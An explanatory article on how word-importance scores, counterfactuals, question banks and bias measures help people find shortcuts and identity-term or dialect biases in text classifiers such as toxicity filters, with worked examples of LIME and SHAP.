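# Explaining text classifiers to find their bugs and biases

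## How text classifiers go wrong, and who inspects them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, usually by giving each label a score. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, companies use them to send documents to the right department, and websites use them to decide which comments to show. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands or millions of texts, and a training program adjusts the model until its labels mostly agree with theirs. Because nobody writes the rules down, there are none to consult when a harmless comment is removed and its author asks why.

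Researchers have therefore built methods for explaining what a classifier does. Some methods score each word by how much it contributed to a decision, others search for a small edit that would change the decision, and others examine the model as a whole. Researchers hope these explanations will expose bugs. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey, defines a bug as any contamination of the training or prediction process that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. This definition covers a model that gets one answer right for a bad reason and will get the next one wrong. Researchers disagree about how often people who read explanations find such bugs, and how often a finding leads to a repair.

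### From a text to a decision

Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and developers adapt it to many labelling tasks. A classifier built on BERT first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine the lists, so that "black" gets different numbers in "black coffee" than in "black people". A final layer computes one number per label, and a standard formula converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1.

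To turn a classifier's score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold. A website might, for example, hide every comment that scores 0.7 or higher. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless texts (false positives), while raising it lets more abusive texts through (false negatives). The website's operator usually chooses the threshold and what happens next. Some operators delete flagged comments automatically, while others send comments near the threshold to a human moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes both arrangements.

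Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, long the standard toxicity classifier, normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Real comment sections don't have that proportion, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that a comment is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and finds that researchers still use cutoffs such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Other services set the threshold themselves and say little about it. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared scores with verdicts and inferred that OpenAI's moderation service flags hate speech from about 0.40, and Mistral's from 0.629.

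A badly placed threshold can make a decent classifier perform poorly. In the *Lost in Moderation* audit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It ranked the sentences much better than this, scoring a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time.

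### Why high accuracy can hide a shortcut

Developers often judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test texts that it labels correctly. But accuracy can miss a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that occurs with a label in the training data but is not a real reason for it. The test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so a shortcut that works on the training texts will normally work on the test texts too.

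Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of 20 Newsgroups, a widely used set of posts from internet discussion groups, which a classifier has to sort by topic. Some punctuation marks appear more often in one group because of its members' writing habits. A classifier can learn to recognise the topic by the punctuation, which will work well on other posts by the same people but won't help with anyone else's writing.

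Hate speech datasets have a worse version of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a set of short human-written posts, for sentences containing neutral words for minority groups, and found that 85% of them were labeled "hate speech". A classifier could flag every such sentence and be right 85% of the time without learning anything about hate.

Shortcuts are also hard to notice when they affect few test examples. If a test set of 10,000 comments included 50 harmless ones containing the word "gay", a classifier that wrongly flagged all 50 would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Its developers would see 94.5% instead of 95% and probably wouldn't be concerned.

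### What is in use at the end of 2026

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but it will stay active only until December 31. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will not help users migrate. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Perspective started in 2017, was free, and by 2021 handled 500 million requests a day for customers including the New York Times.

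No single product has replaced Perspective. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to large language models that receive the moderation policy as ordinary prose. Some of these are guard models, which their developers have tuned for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma is given a comment and a written policy and asked whether the comment breaks the policy. Its score reflects how probable the model rates "Yes" relative to "No". A platform can also put its policy into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Perspective users got this advice in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse.

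Classifiers that learn from labelled examples are still in use. Amazon's moderation service ran on BERT-type models when Hartmann and colleagues tested it in 2024, and Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's own data. Such classifiers can also be more accurate. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) summarises SLM-Mod, a test on 150,000 Reddit comments in which small language models with task-specific training beat large ones that were only prompted. The average gains were 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall, the share of rule-breaking comments that a model catches.

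One clear advantage of the prompt is that a platform can change its policy by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling data and retraining. But as Hartmann and colleagues observe in their history of Perspective, whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as toxic, and people track versions of prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

### Identity terms and dialect

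Jigsaw discovered the best-known bug in its own toxicity classifiers. In early evaluations, they rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic only because the sentences named an identity. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw studied the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They attributed it to imbalances in the training data. If identity terms, meaning words that name a social group, appear too often in abusive comments and too rarely in ordinary ones, the model learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. To measure the effect, they filled simple sentence templates with different identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences have plain grammar and no stereotypes, so if two versions of a sentence get different scores, the identity term is probably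 the cause.

A year later, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported a related bias in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Models trained on several widely used collections were up to two times more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The bias began with the annotators, who were insensitive to differences in dialect. Tweets with surface features of African American English tended to receive higher toxicity ratings. Sap and colleagues proposed drawing annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect before they rated it.

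Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't remove this bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven collections and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers again had a higher false-positive rate for African American English. Sap and colleagues had proposed telling human annotators about a tweet's dialect. When the language models' prompt mentioned the dialect, tweets in it were classified as hateful or offensive more often.

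Commercial services still had the identity-term problem in 2024, six years after it became public knowledge. In the *Lost in Moderation* audit, replacing a majority-group word with "gay" raised hate scores by 0.24 on average. The five audited services flagged between 41% (OpenAI) and 77% (Google) of the harmless posts in HateXplain. The worst single result was on ToxiGen, where Google's service classed 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

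The newest audit concerns reclaimed slurs, words that members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, plus Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The models agreed poorly with the community, with overall scores between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post.

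Two caveats apply to these results. WildGuard's developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so free-standing posts are unfamiliar to it. GPT-4o is also far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, since *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a speaker's linguistic identity affects hate speech labels, found larger models more robust. Still, all the systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, an error in the same direction as the one Sap and colleagues measured in 2019.

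### Two measures of bias

Inspectors need numbers to compare classifiers, and two measures recur in the literature. The versions here come from *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to test whether word scores expose biased hate speech predictions.

Group disparity compares error rates. For each group $g$, take the error rate $r_g$, measure how far it lies from the average $\bar{r}$ of all the groups' rates, and add up the distances:

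$$\text{disparity} = \sum_{g} |r_g - \bar{r}|$$

Suppose a classifier sees 100 harmless comments about each of two groups and flags 30 in the first group and 10 in the second. The false-positive rates are 30% and 10%, and their mean is 20%. Each rate differs from the mean by 10 points, so the disparity, which is the sum of these differences, is 20 points. With two groups, the disparity equals the gap between their rates. It tends to grow with more groups, so a disparity over five religions is not directly comparable to one over two genders.

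Individual unfairness looks at one text at a time. Take the score $f(x)$ of a text, replace the identity term with the terms for other groups, and compare the original score with the average score of the $k$ altered versions:

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g'} f(x^{(g')}) \right|$$

In another invented example, a classifier gives "My gay neighbour plays loud music" a toxicity score of 0.71. The score is 0.25 with "straight" in place of "gay", and 0.61 with "bisexual". These two scores average 0.43, so the individual unfairness is 0.71 minus 0.43, or 0.28. At a threshold of 0.7, a website would hide the complaint about the gay neighbour and publish the other two.

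Averaging before taking the difference can hide unequal treatment. If the altered versions had scored 0.51 and 0.91, their mean would be 0.71 and the unfairness zero, even though the classifier treats the three neighbours differently. The sentence must also still make sense after the swap, and often it doesn't. "My Muslim neighbour is fasting for Ramadan" is strange with "Christian" in place of "Muslim", and a changed score might reflect that strangeness rather than bias.

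Group disparity avoids that difficulty, but Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit that it assumes the test labels are right and the comments about each group are equally hard to judge. The two measures can also give opposite results. A classifier that ignored identity terms would have zero individual unfairness but could still flag harmless comments in African American English far more often than other harmless comments.

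### Who inspects, and what they can see

An inspector is anyone who examines a classifier for faults. Its developers are in the best position to do this, because they have the training data and the model's internal numbers, and they can retrain it. But they may not know the subject well. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention a classifier for medical records, whose developers would have to ask doctors whether the words it depends on make medical sense.

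Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, which means they can submit texts and read the outputs, and this can be slow. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries for *Lost in Moderation*. Because some services accept only one query per second, working out the contribution of each word took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and for Microsoft's service. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a way to estimate bias with fewer queries by choosing each batch of test texts based on earlier answers. Auditing is also harder if the provider changes the model without notice. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Open-weight models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are easier to audit because auditors can download a fixed copy and query it without limit, though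 the training data may still be unavailable.

A platform's moderators see the comment and perhaps the classifier's score, and have to decide quickly. A person whose comment was removed sees even less, often only that it is gone and whatever notice the law requires the platform to send.

These people need different kinds of explanation. A local explanation covers one prediction on one text, such as why the complaint about the gay neighbour scored 0.71. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across texts, such as whether "gay" tends to raise the score wherever it appears. Local explanations can be combined into a global one. Hartmann and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to the score in sentences that a service had got wrong, then grouped similar words and averaged the results. For harmless ToxiGen sentences that Google's service had flagged, 26 of the 50 strongest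 groups of words were identity terms.

The person whose comment is missing wants a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A developer could spend weeks reading local explanations and still miss the pattern. Global explanations describe the model as a whole, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that for a complex model they leave out so much detail that less obvious bugs can escape notice.

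## The questions inspectors ask and current explanations leave unanswered

An inspector's question determines whether they need a local or a global explanation. *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) was an early attempt to let people question a text classifier. It describes an email program that sorted messages into folders and offered nine "why" questions in its menus. Users could ask why a message was going to one folder and not another, why a word mattered to a folder, or why a recent change had made no difference to a message.

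The program used naive Bayes, a simple method that was common in spam filters. For each folder $f$ and each word $i$, it stores the probability $p_{i,f}$ that a message in the folder contains the word. To score a folder, it multiplies the folder's overall share of messages, $P(f)$, by one factor for every word in the vocabulary:

$$\text{score}(f) = P(f)\prod_{i \text{ present}} p_{i,f}\prod_{i \text{ absent}} (1-p_{i,f})$$

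Suppose 60% of the messages in the Systems folder contain "please", but only 30% of those in Resumes do. A message with "please" gets a factor of 0.6 for Systems and 0.3 for Resumes, which favours Systems two to one. A message without the word gets 0.4 and 0.7, which favours Resumes. Words that aren't in a message therefore affect where it goes. The same team had found in earlier work that users struggled with this idea.

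The program answered each question with a short text, and for three of the questions it also drew a bar chart. Each bar showed one word's probability on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required". If a user asked why a message wasn't going to Systems, the chart put the bars for Systems beside those for the current folder. Users could drag the bars to change the classifier, and the program re-sorted the inbox at once. The chart was an accurate explanation because it displayed the model's own numbers, but no such chart exists for BERT and its successors.

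Kulesza and colleagues asked 11 pairs of students without a computer science background to sort 50 messages from the energy company Enron and improve the classifier as they went. In 40 minutes, the pairs ran into 29 obstacles on average. About 41% of these involved choosing which word or message to change, 29% involved understanding how a change affected the rest of the system, and only about 3% involved the meaning of the program's feedback. The students could get a correct explanation of the classifier's decisions whenever they wanted, but they didn't know what to do with it. The vocabulary had about 16,000 words, and changing the weight of many of them had little or no effect. Pairs who concentrated on one folder at a time also found that the classifier began putting most of the remaining mail in that folder.

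The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how much the answers helped. It does show that inspectors need to know not only why a classifier made a prediction, but also where to intervene and what else will change if they do.

### A bank of questions

The most widely used collection of such questions is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller developed at IBM and presented in *Questioning the AI* (2020). They worked out which questions people could answer with each existing explanation method, and arrived at nine categories of questions.

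The hidden comment about the gay neighbour can illustrate these categories. Inspectors ask "why" to learn what led the filter to hide it, and "why not" to learn why the filter didn't publish it. They ask "what if" to learn what the filter would do if someone changed the comment, for example by replacing "gay" with "straight". They ask "how to be that" to learn what change would get the comment published, and "how to still be this" to learn how much of it could change with the filter still hiding it. "How" questions concern the filter's general logic. The other three categories cover the training data, the output and the filter's performance.

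Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on IBM's AI products. The interviewees recalled what their users had wanted to know and went through the categories on cards. The categories covered 124 of the 170 user questions in the transcripts. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new types: how the system will change over time, how to improve it, why it uses a certain feature or kind of data, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had with it.

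The interviewees often ranked the card with "why" and "why not" at the top, and they had the most trouble with "why not". People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and they want to know why what they expected didn't happen. Several interviewees who worked with text said that highlighting the influential words didn't answer this. One had tried LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, on a tool for managing stock. With LIME, she could see that a pair of trousers was predicted not to sell because of its boot cut, but she wanted to know "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

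Questions about data were also more important than the original question bank suggested. Users wanted to know how large the training sample was, whom it left out and what biases it had. Questions about performance ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Interviewees doubted that an accuracy figure would mean much to users, who needed to know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

Shen and Huang (2021) checked how well research on language models met these needs in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*. They sorted 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 by form of explanation and matched each form to the bank's 43 questions. About 44% of the work highlighted parts of the input. By their estimate, roughly 75% of the work could help explain why a text got its label, but under 1% could help explain why it got that label instead of another. No form of explanation gave a good answer to ten of the questions,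 including what the limitations and biases of the data are, what data the system is not using, and how to improve it. Another eight, such as how often the system makes mistakes, needed only ordinary documentation.

Shen and Huang point out that 16 of the 43 questions concern what a system can't do or didn't decide, and they call for more counterfactual explanations. The count is weak evidence of demand, because the question bank was developed from a list of explanation methods, some of which were counterfactual. In the IBM interviews, only three user questions were of the "what if" or "how to be" type, though users may not have thought to ask more because few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time. The call for "why not" answers has better support, since the interviewees had encountered that need in their own products.

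Another weakness of the bank is that it relies on what designers at one company remembered about their users. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, observed users directly. Twelve art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each while they used an AI tool to search museum collections for images. Three researchers compared the historians' remarks with the bank, which by then had 49 questions, and added 11. Some of the new questions were about the interface, such as what a button does. Others were about how a setting affects the results, whether the system learns from the user's behaviour, what updates have changed and who is responsible for the system.

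Several of these questions about an image search tool apply easily to a toxicity filter, even though the two are very different. The threshold is a setting, for example, and a moderator might ask which hidden comments would reappear if it rose from 0.7 to 0.8. Questions about updates also apply, as Perspective's changed scores showed. Sipos and colleagues also found the question bank hard to apply in places, often matching the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

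### Developers, other users and the methods they have

Developers and other users rely on different explanations. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, collected about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models and had a language model classify them by field and method. They treated papers from language-technology research as developers' work and papers from other fields as mostly non-developers' work. Studies of a model's internal components were five times more common among the developers' papers.

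The other fields also differed from one another. In healthcare, where patients and therapists care about individual cases, 66.5% of the papers used local explanations. In neuroscience, 75% used global ones. Calderon and Reichart expected social scientists, who study general phenomena, to prefer global explanations too, but 57.7% of the papers in the social sciences used local ones.

These figures show what researchers used, which isn't always what they needed. Calderon and Reichart suspect that people outside the field often choose LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring features, because the software is popular and well documented. Among papers from other fields, 48.7% of those that used large language models relied on plain-language explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that didn't. Convenience may explain this too, since a platform that prompts a language model to moderate comments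 can get such an explanation by asking for one. Calderon and Reichart call the rapid adoption of these explanations concerning, because researchers still dispute how reliable they are.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. According to the participant list, ten worked in industry and five at universities, in nine countries. They had used explanations in various projects, including ones on hate speech, misinformation, insurance claims and matching résumés to jobs. Eight people mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME, and six mentioned methods that calculate how sensitive the output is to each word.

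Only four of the 15 found their methods sufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues don't break down the other 11 by reason, but answers to a separate question about challenges suggest some. The industry interviewees had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good, and methods were hard to compare. Some methods were too slow for live use or too costly for large models, and some software was no longer maintained. Clients could find an explanation unclear even when it made sense to an engineer, and engineers who didn't know medicine couldn't judge explanations of medical texts.

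Only 14 of the 94 experts contacted agreed to take part, and the fifteenth interviewee came through a referral, so the group can't represent a profession. Most wanted explanations mainly to justify decisions and win users' trust, and fewer mentioned debugging, so their dissatisfaction is only partly about finding bugs. But they wanted explanations to be faithful, meaning true to what the model relied on, as well as easy to understand.

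### Questions for a toxicity filter

The table below applies the bank's questions, and others not in the bank, to a filter that hides comments. For several, the best available answer comes from a test rather than an explanation.

| Question | Best available answer | What stays unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the filter hide this comment? | Word-importance scores | Why the filter gives those words weight |
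| What change would have got it published? | A counterfactual explanation | Which of many possible edits reflects the filter's usual behaviour |
| Would another group's name have changed the decision? | New scores for the same comment with other identity terms | Bias without identity terms, such as bias against a dialect |
| How much could the wording change with the comment still hidden? | New scores for many rewordings | Rewordings that nobody tried |
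| Is this one error or a pattern? | Word scores averaged over many errors, or sentence templates | Patterns outside the chosen texts |
| What is the filter ignoring? | New scores after adding or removing context | The effect of information that the filter never receives |
| What in the training data caused the error? | The training examples with the most influence on the decision | Almost everything, for an inspector without the data |
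| How often is the filter wrong, and about whom? | Error rates for each group | Error rates on this site's own comments, if the test texts differ |
| Would a fix break something else? | The same tests before and after the fix | Damage to kinds of comments outside the tests |
| Has an update changed the decisions? | A fixed set of comments, scored again at intervals | What the provider changed, and why |

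The question about another group's name is the easiest for an outsider to answer. It takes black-box access and a few queries, and the answer comes from the filter itself. The main difficulty, as with individual unfairness, is that some sentences stop making sense after the names are swapped. Each swap also tests only one comment, and "gay" may raise the score in a complaint about noise but not in a film review.

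An inspector has to look at many decisions to find out whether an error belongs to a pattern. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested a middle way between local and global explanations: explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the harmless comments that a filter flagged. As of 2021, they knew of no debugging study that had tried this. Hartmann and colleagues later did something close to this in their audit by averaging word scores over misjudged sentences. However, someone must first establish which decisions were wrong, and a moderator handling a single complaint has no set of known errors to examine.

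It is harder to find out what the filter ignores, because most explanations show what had an effect. A word may score near zero even if the filter uses it. If a comment contains two slurs and either is enough to push the filter's score to 0.95, deleting one at a time barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant. Explanations can also leave out relevant context because the filter never received it. A filter that receives only the text of a comment can't take into account that the author belongs to the group targeted by a slur they are reclaiming, or that they are quoting an insult to object to it in a longer thread. Word scores won't reveal this omission because they cover only the words in the comment. An inspector can test whether the missing context matters only if the filter accepts it as input.

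Tracing an error to the training data requires more access. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given example had not been in the training data. In the gay neighbour example, the most influential examples might be abusive comments that contain "gay", and a developer could check their labels or add harmless comments with the word. An outside auditor can't do this without the data. With a prompted language model, the cause could lie in the written policy or in the huge body of text the model was trained on. Anyone who controls the prompt can reword the policy and see whether the error goes away. If it stays, they still won't know which training texts caused it.

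An explanation of the current filter cannot show whether a fix would break something else. If a developer reduces the influence of "gay", the neighbour comment will reappear, but so may abuse that uses the word as an insult. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of "local decision pitfalls", in which changes that improve individual predictions make the classifier worse overall. They recommend that a debugging tool update its results after every change and let people undo it. Kulesza's email program updated its predictions for the whole inbox, yet its users still struggled to work out how one change led to another. Developers of a toxicity filter would need to run the same tests before and after a fix, including tests on abusive comments.

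### Putting the questions in conversation

An inspector with several questions needs several explanation methods and has to know which one suits each question. Conversational tools choose the method for the inspector. TalkToModel, an early example, answered typed questions about models that work on tables of data. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text models, including a BERT-type classifier that labels tweets as offensive or not with about 81% accuracy.

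A user of InterroLang might type "Which words are most important?" A small language model matches the question to one of a fixed set of operations and identifies the tweet it refers to. The program then runs the operation and, in most cases, puts the result into a prepared sentence. It stores the last tweet, so the user can then ask how to flip "its" label. The operations include word scores, counterfactual edits, similar training texts and a summary of the classifier's mistakes. For the offensive-tweet classifier, the program interpreted about 84% of the study participants' questions correctly.

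Participants rated individual answers about this classifier and two models for other tasks. They rated 69% of the summaries of mistakes as helpful, but only 42% of the word scores and 27% of the counterfactual edits. The low rating for counterfactuals may be due more to the software that wrote the edits than to the idea of using counterfactuals. The high rating for summaries of mistakes fits the IBM interviews, in which designers said that users need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

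Feldhus and colleagues also ran a form of simulation test, in which participants had to work out the model's label without seeing it. They did so more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation, and did especially well with word scores and plain-language explanations. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than predicting labels for new texts, because an explanation that mentions "insults related to body shaming" almost reveals the label. InterroLang's plain-language explanations also came from separate language models, which wrote plausible justifications without examining how the classifier had reached its decision. A participant could guess the label correctly from such a justification without learning about any shortcut the classifier had used.

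InterroLang makes a similar compromise on training data. Influence functions take a lot of computation, so it instead retrieves the training texts closest in meaning to the tweet. A similar text may have had no effect on the decision, but a user who asks what caused an error could easily mistake it for the cause.

Newer tools use large language models to interpret the questions, which should reduce misreadings. There is still little evidence that chat works better than a dashboard of charts. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares the two for a simple medical classifier, but only five of its ten participants completed the study properly.

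Better access to explanations also doesn't stop people from reading too much into them. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) showed nine people three explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants mostly understood what an explanation contained, but when asked for something it didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. One explanation was a curve showing how the score would change if a single feature changed, and participants treated its shape as a measure of the feature's importance. Neither a dashboard with more explanations nor a chatbot that picked the right one reliably corrected them.

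Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and supplies one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. The same approach could help a moderator who sees a high score for "gay" in one comment and concludes that the filter penalises the word everywhere. The chatbot would explain that the score applies only to this comment and offer an average over many others. But Xuan and colleagues tested it on a credit model with six features, whereas a comment filter handles thousands of words whose effects depend on the words around them.

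## The case for scoring the words behind each decision

The main argument for word-importance scores is that many people who could recognise a fault in a toxicity filter don't know how the filter works, but do know what words mean. If "gay" has by far the highest score in a comment complaining about noise, a reader needs no training in machine learning to see that the filter is hiding the comment for a bad reason. The reader can also tell the developers which word contributed most to the wrong decision. In experiments, people with no technical background used word scores to choose the better of two classifiers, and then to improve the worse one in a few minutes.

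### How LIME scores words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain any classifier that returns a score, without looking inside it. LIME relies on a simple formula, which can often approximate how even a very complicated classifier scores texts that closely resemble the one being explained.

LIME makes thousands of copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, so a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing five. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, with a base score plus a fixed amount for each word that is present. The formula is sparse, using only a few words, such as six or ten. The fixed amounts are the word-importance scores.

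In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a copy with words missing, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each word present and a zero for each word absent. The classifier's score for the copy is $f(z)$, so the squared term measures how far the formula's score is from the classifier's. The closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if the formula uses more than $K$ words, and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights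 to zero, and then calculates their weights by ordinary least squares.

In an invented example, the filter gives the comment "My gay neighbour plays loud music" a score of 0.71, and LIME may delete only "gay" and "loud". The score is 0.22 without "gay", 0.65 without "loud", and 0.20 without either. If all four versions have equal weight, the best formula for the score is 0.19, plus 0.47 if "gay" is present, plus 0.04 if "loud" is present.

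| Version of the comment | Filter's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Without "gay" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Without "loud" | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Without both | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The 0.47 for "gay" is an average, because deleting the word lowers the score by 0.49 if "loud" is still there and by 0.45 if it isn't. Weighting the versions by their closeness to the original would change the result slightly. If the versions with one missing word counted half as much as the original, and the version with two missing words a quarter as much, "gay" would get 0.48 and "loud" 0.05.

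Deleting several words at once also helps with the comment that scores 0.95 if it contains either of two slurs. If the comment scores 0.15 with both slurs deleted, LIME with equal weights gives each slur 0.40, whereas deleting one word at a time would give both zero. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared LIME with a method that removes one feature at a time. That method did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where a single change often doesn't affect the prediction.

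An inspector can also check an explanation directly by removing the words it highlights. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that introduces the method, describes a newsgroup post that a classifier assigned to "atheism" with a probability of 0.57. LIME attributed 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the post's technical header. The formula therefore predicted a probability of 0.31 without them, and the classifier's probability was close to that once they were removed. Some explanations fail this check. If a classifier's score varies sharply among very similar texts, no linear formula will fit it well, and researchers still disagree about how faithful the word scores are for models like BERT.

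### SHAP and gradient scores

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for fairly dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP adds the words to an empty text one at a time and measures how much each one raises or lowers the classifier's score. Since the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. In the neighbour example, "gay" adds 0.45 if it comes before "loud" and 0.49 if it comes after, so its score is 0.47. "Loud" gets 0.04. The two add up to 0.51, exactly the difference in the classifier's score between the full comment and the version without either word. LIME's scores matched SHAP's here because there were only two words and all versions had equal weight, but the two methods usually give different scores for longer texts. Longer texts also have far too many orders to try, so the software estimates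 the average. KernelSHAP, a common version, does this by fitting a formula as LIME does, but with different weights.

Gradient methods need access to the model's internal numbers. A BERT-type classifier represents each token with hundreds of numbers, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if one of them changed slightly. The method then has to combine these gradients into one score per token. Averaging them preserves the sign, which shows whether the token pushed the score up or down, while calculating their overall size shows only how sensitive the output is to the token. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over many steps between a blank text and the real one. A developer can calculate plain gradients for every token in one pass through the model, which is much faster than sending it thousands of altered texts.

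Current software makes this fairly easy. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a library that produces word scores for BERT-type classifiers and for language models that generate text. The library can show scores for the predicted label alone or for every label side by side. Showing every label partly answers the "why not" questions that IBM's designers heard from users, because users can see which words counted in favor of the label they had expected.

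### Choosing which texts to read

Someone who wants to judge a whole classifier has to read several explanations, and a random handful might all show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small set of texts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible.

SP-LIME explains every text in a collection and puts the results in a table $W$, with a row for each text and a column for each word. The overall importance of word $j$ is

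$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Suppose "gay" has a score of 0.40 in each of ten explanations, "Muslim" has 0.25 in each of four, and "loud" has 0.04 in one. Their importance is 2, 1 and 0.2. The value of a set of texts is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted only once. SP-LIME first picks the text that adds the most value, which would probably be one with "gay". Further texts with "gay" would add nothing for that word, so the next pick would probably contain "Muslim". SP-LIME stops when it has picked as many texts as the inspector is willing to read. Picking texts one by one doesn't always produce the best possible set, but the result always has at least 63% of the best set's value.

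### The newsgroup experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the approach on posts about Christianity and atheism from 20 Newsgroups, where punctuation and writing habits can give away the topic. Their support vector machine, a common type of classifier at the time, labelled 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

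To find out how well the classifier would do elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, when guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. This version did worse on the newsgroup test posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who relied on test accuracy would therefore have chosen the original version, even though it did worse on text from outside the newsgroups.

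The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of the two classifiers would work better in the real world. The workers knew the basics about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, picked either by SP-LIME or at random, with up to six important words per classifier highlighted in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removed words until the prediction changed. A hundred workers took part in each of the four conditions. Workers in all four were good at identifying the better classifier, and they did best with LIME explanations of posts picked by SP-LIME.

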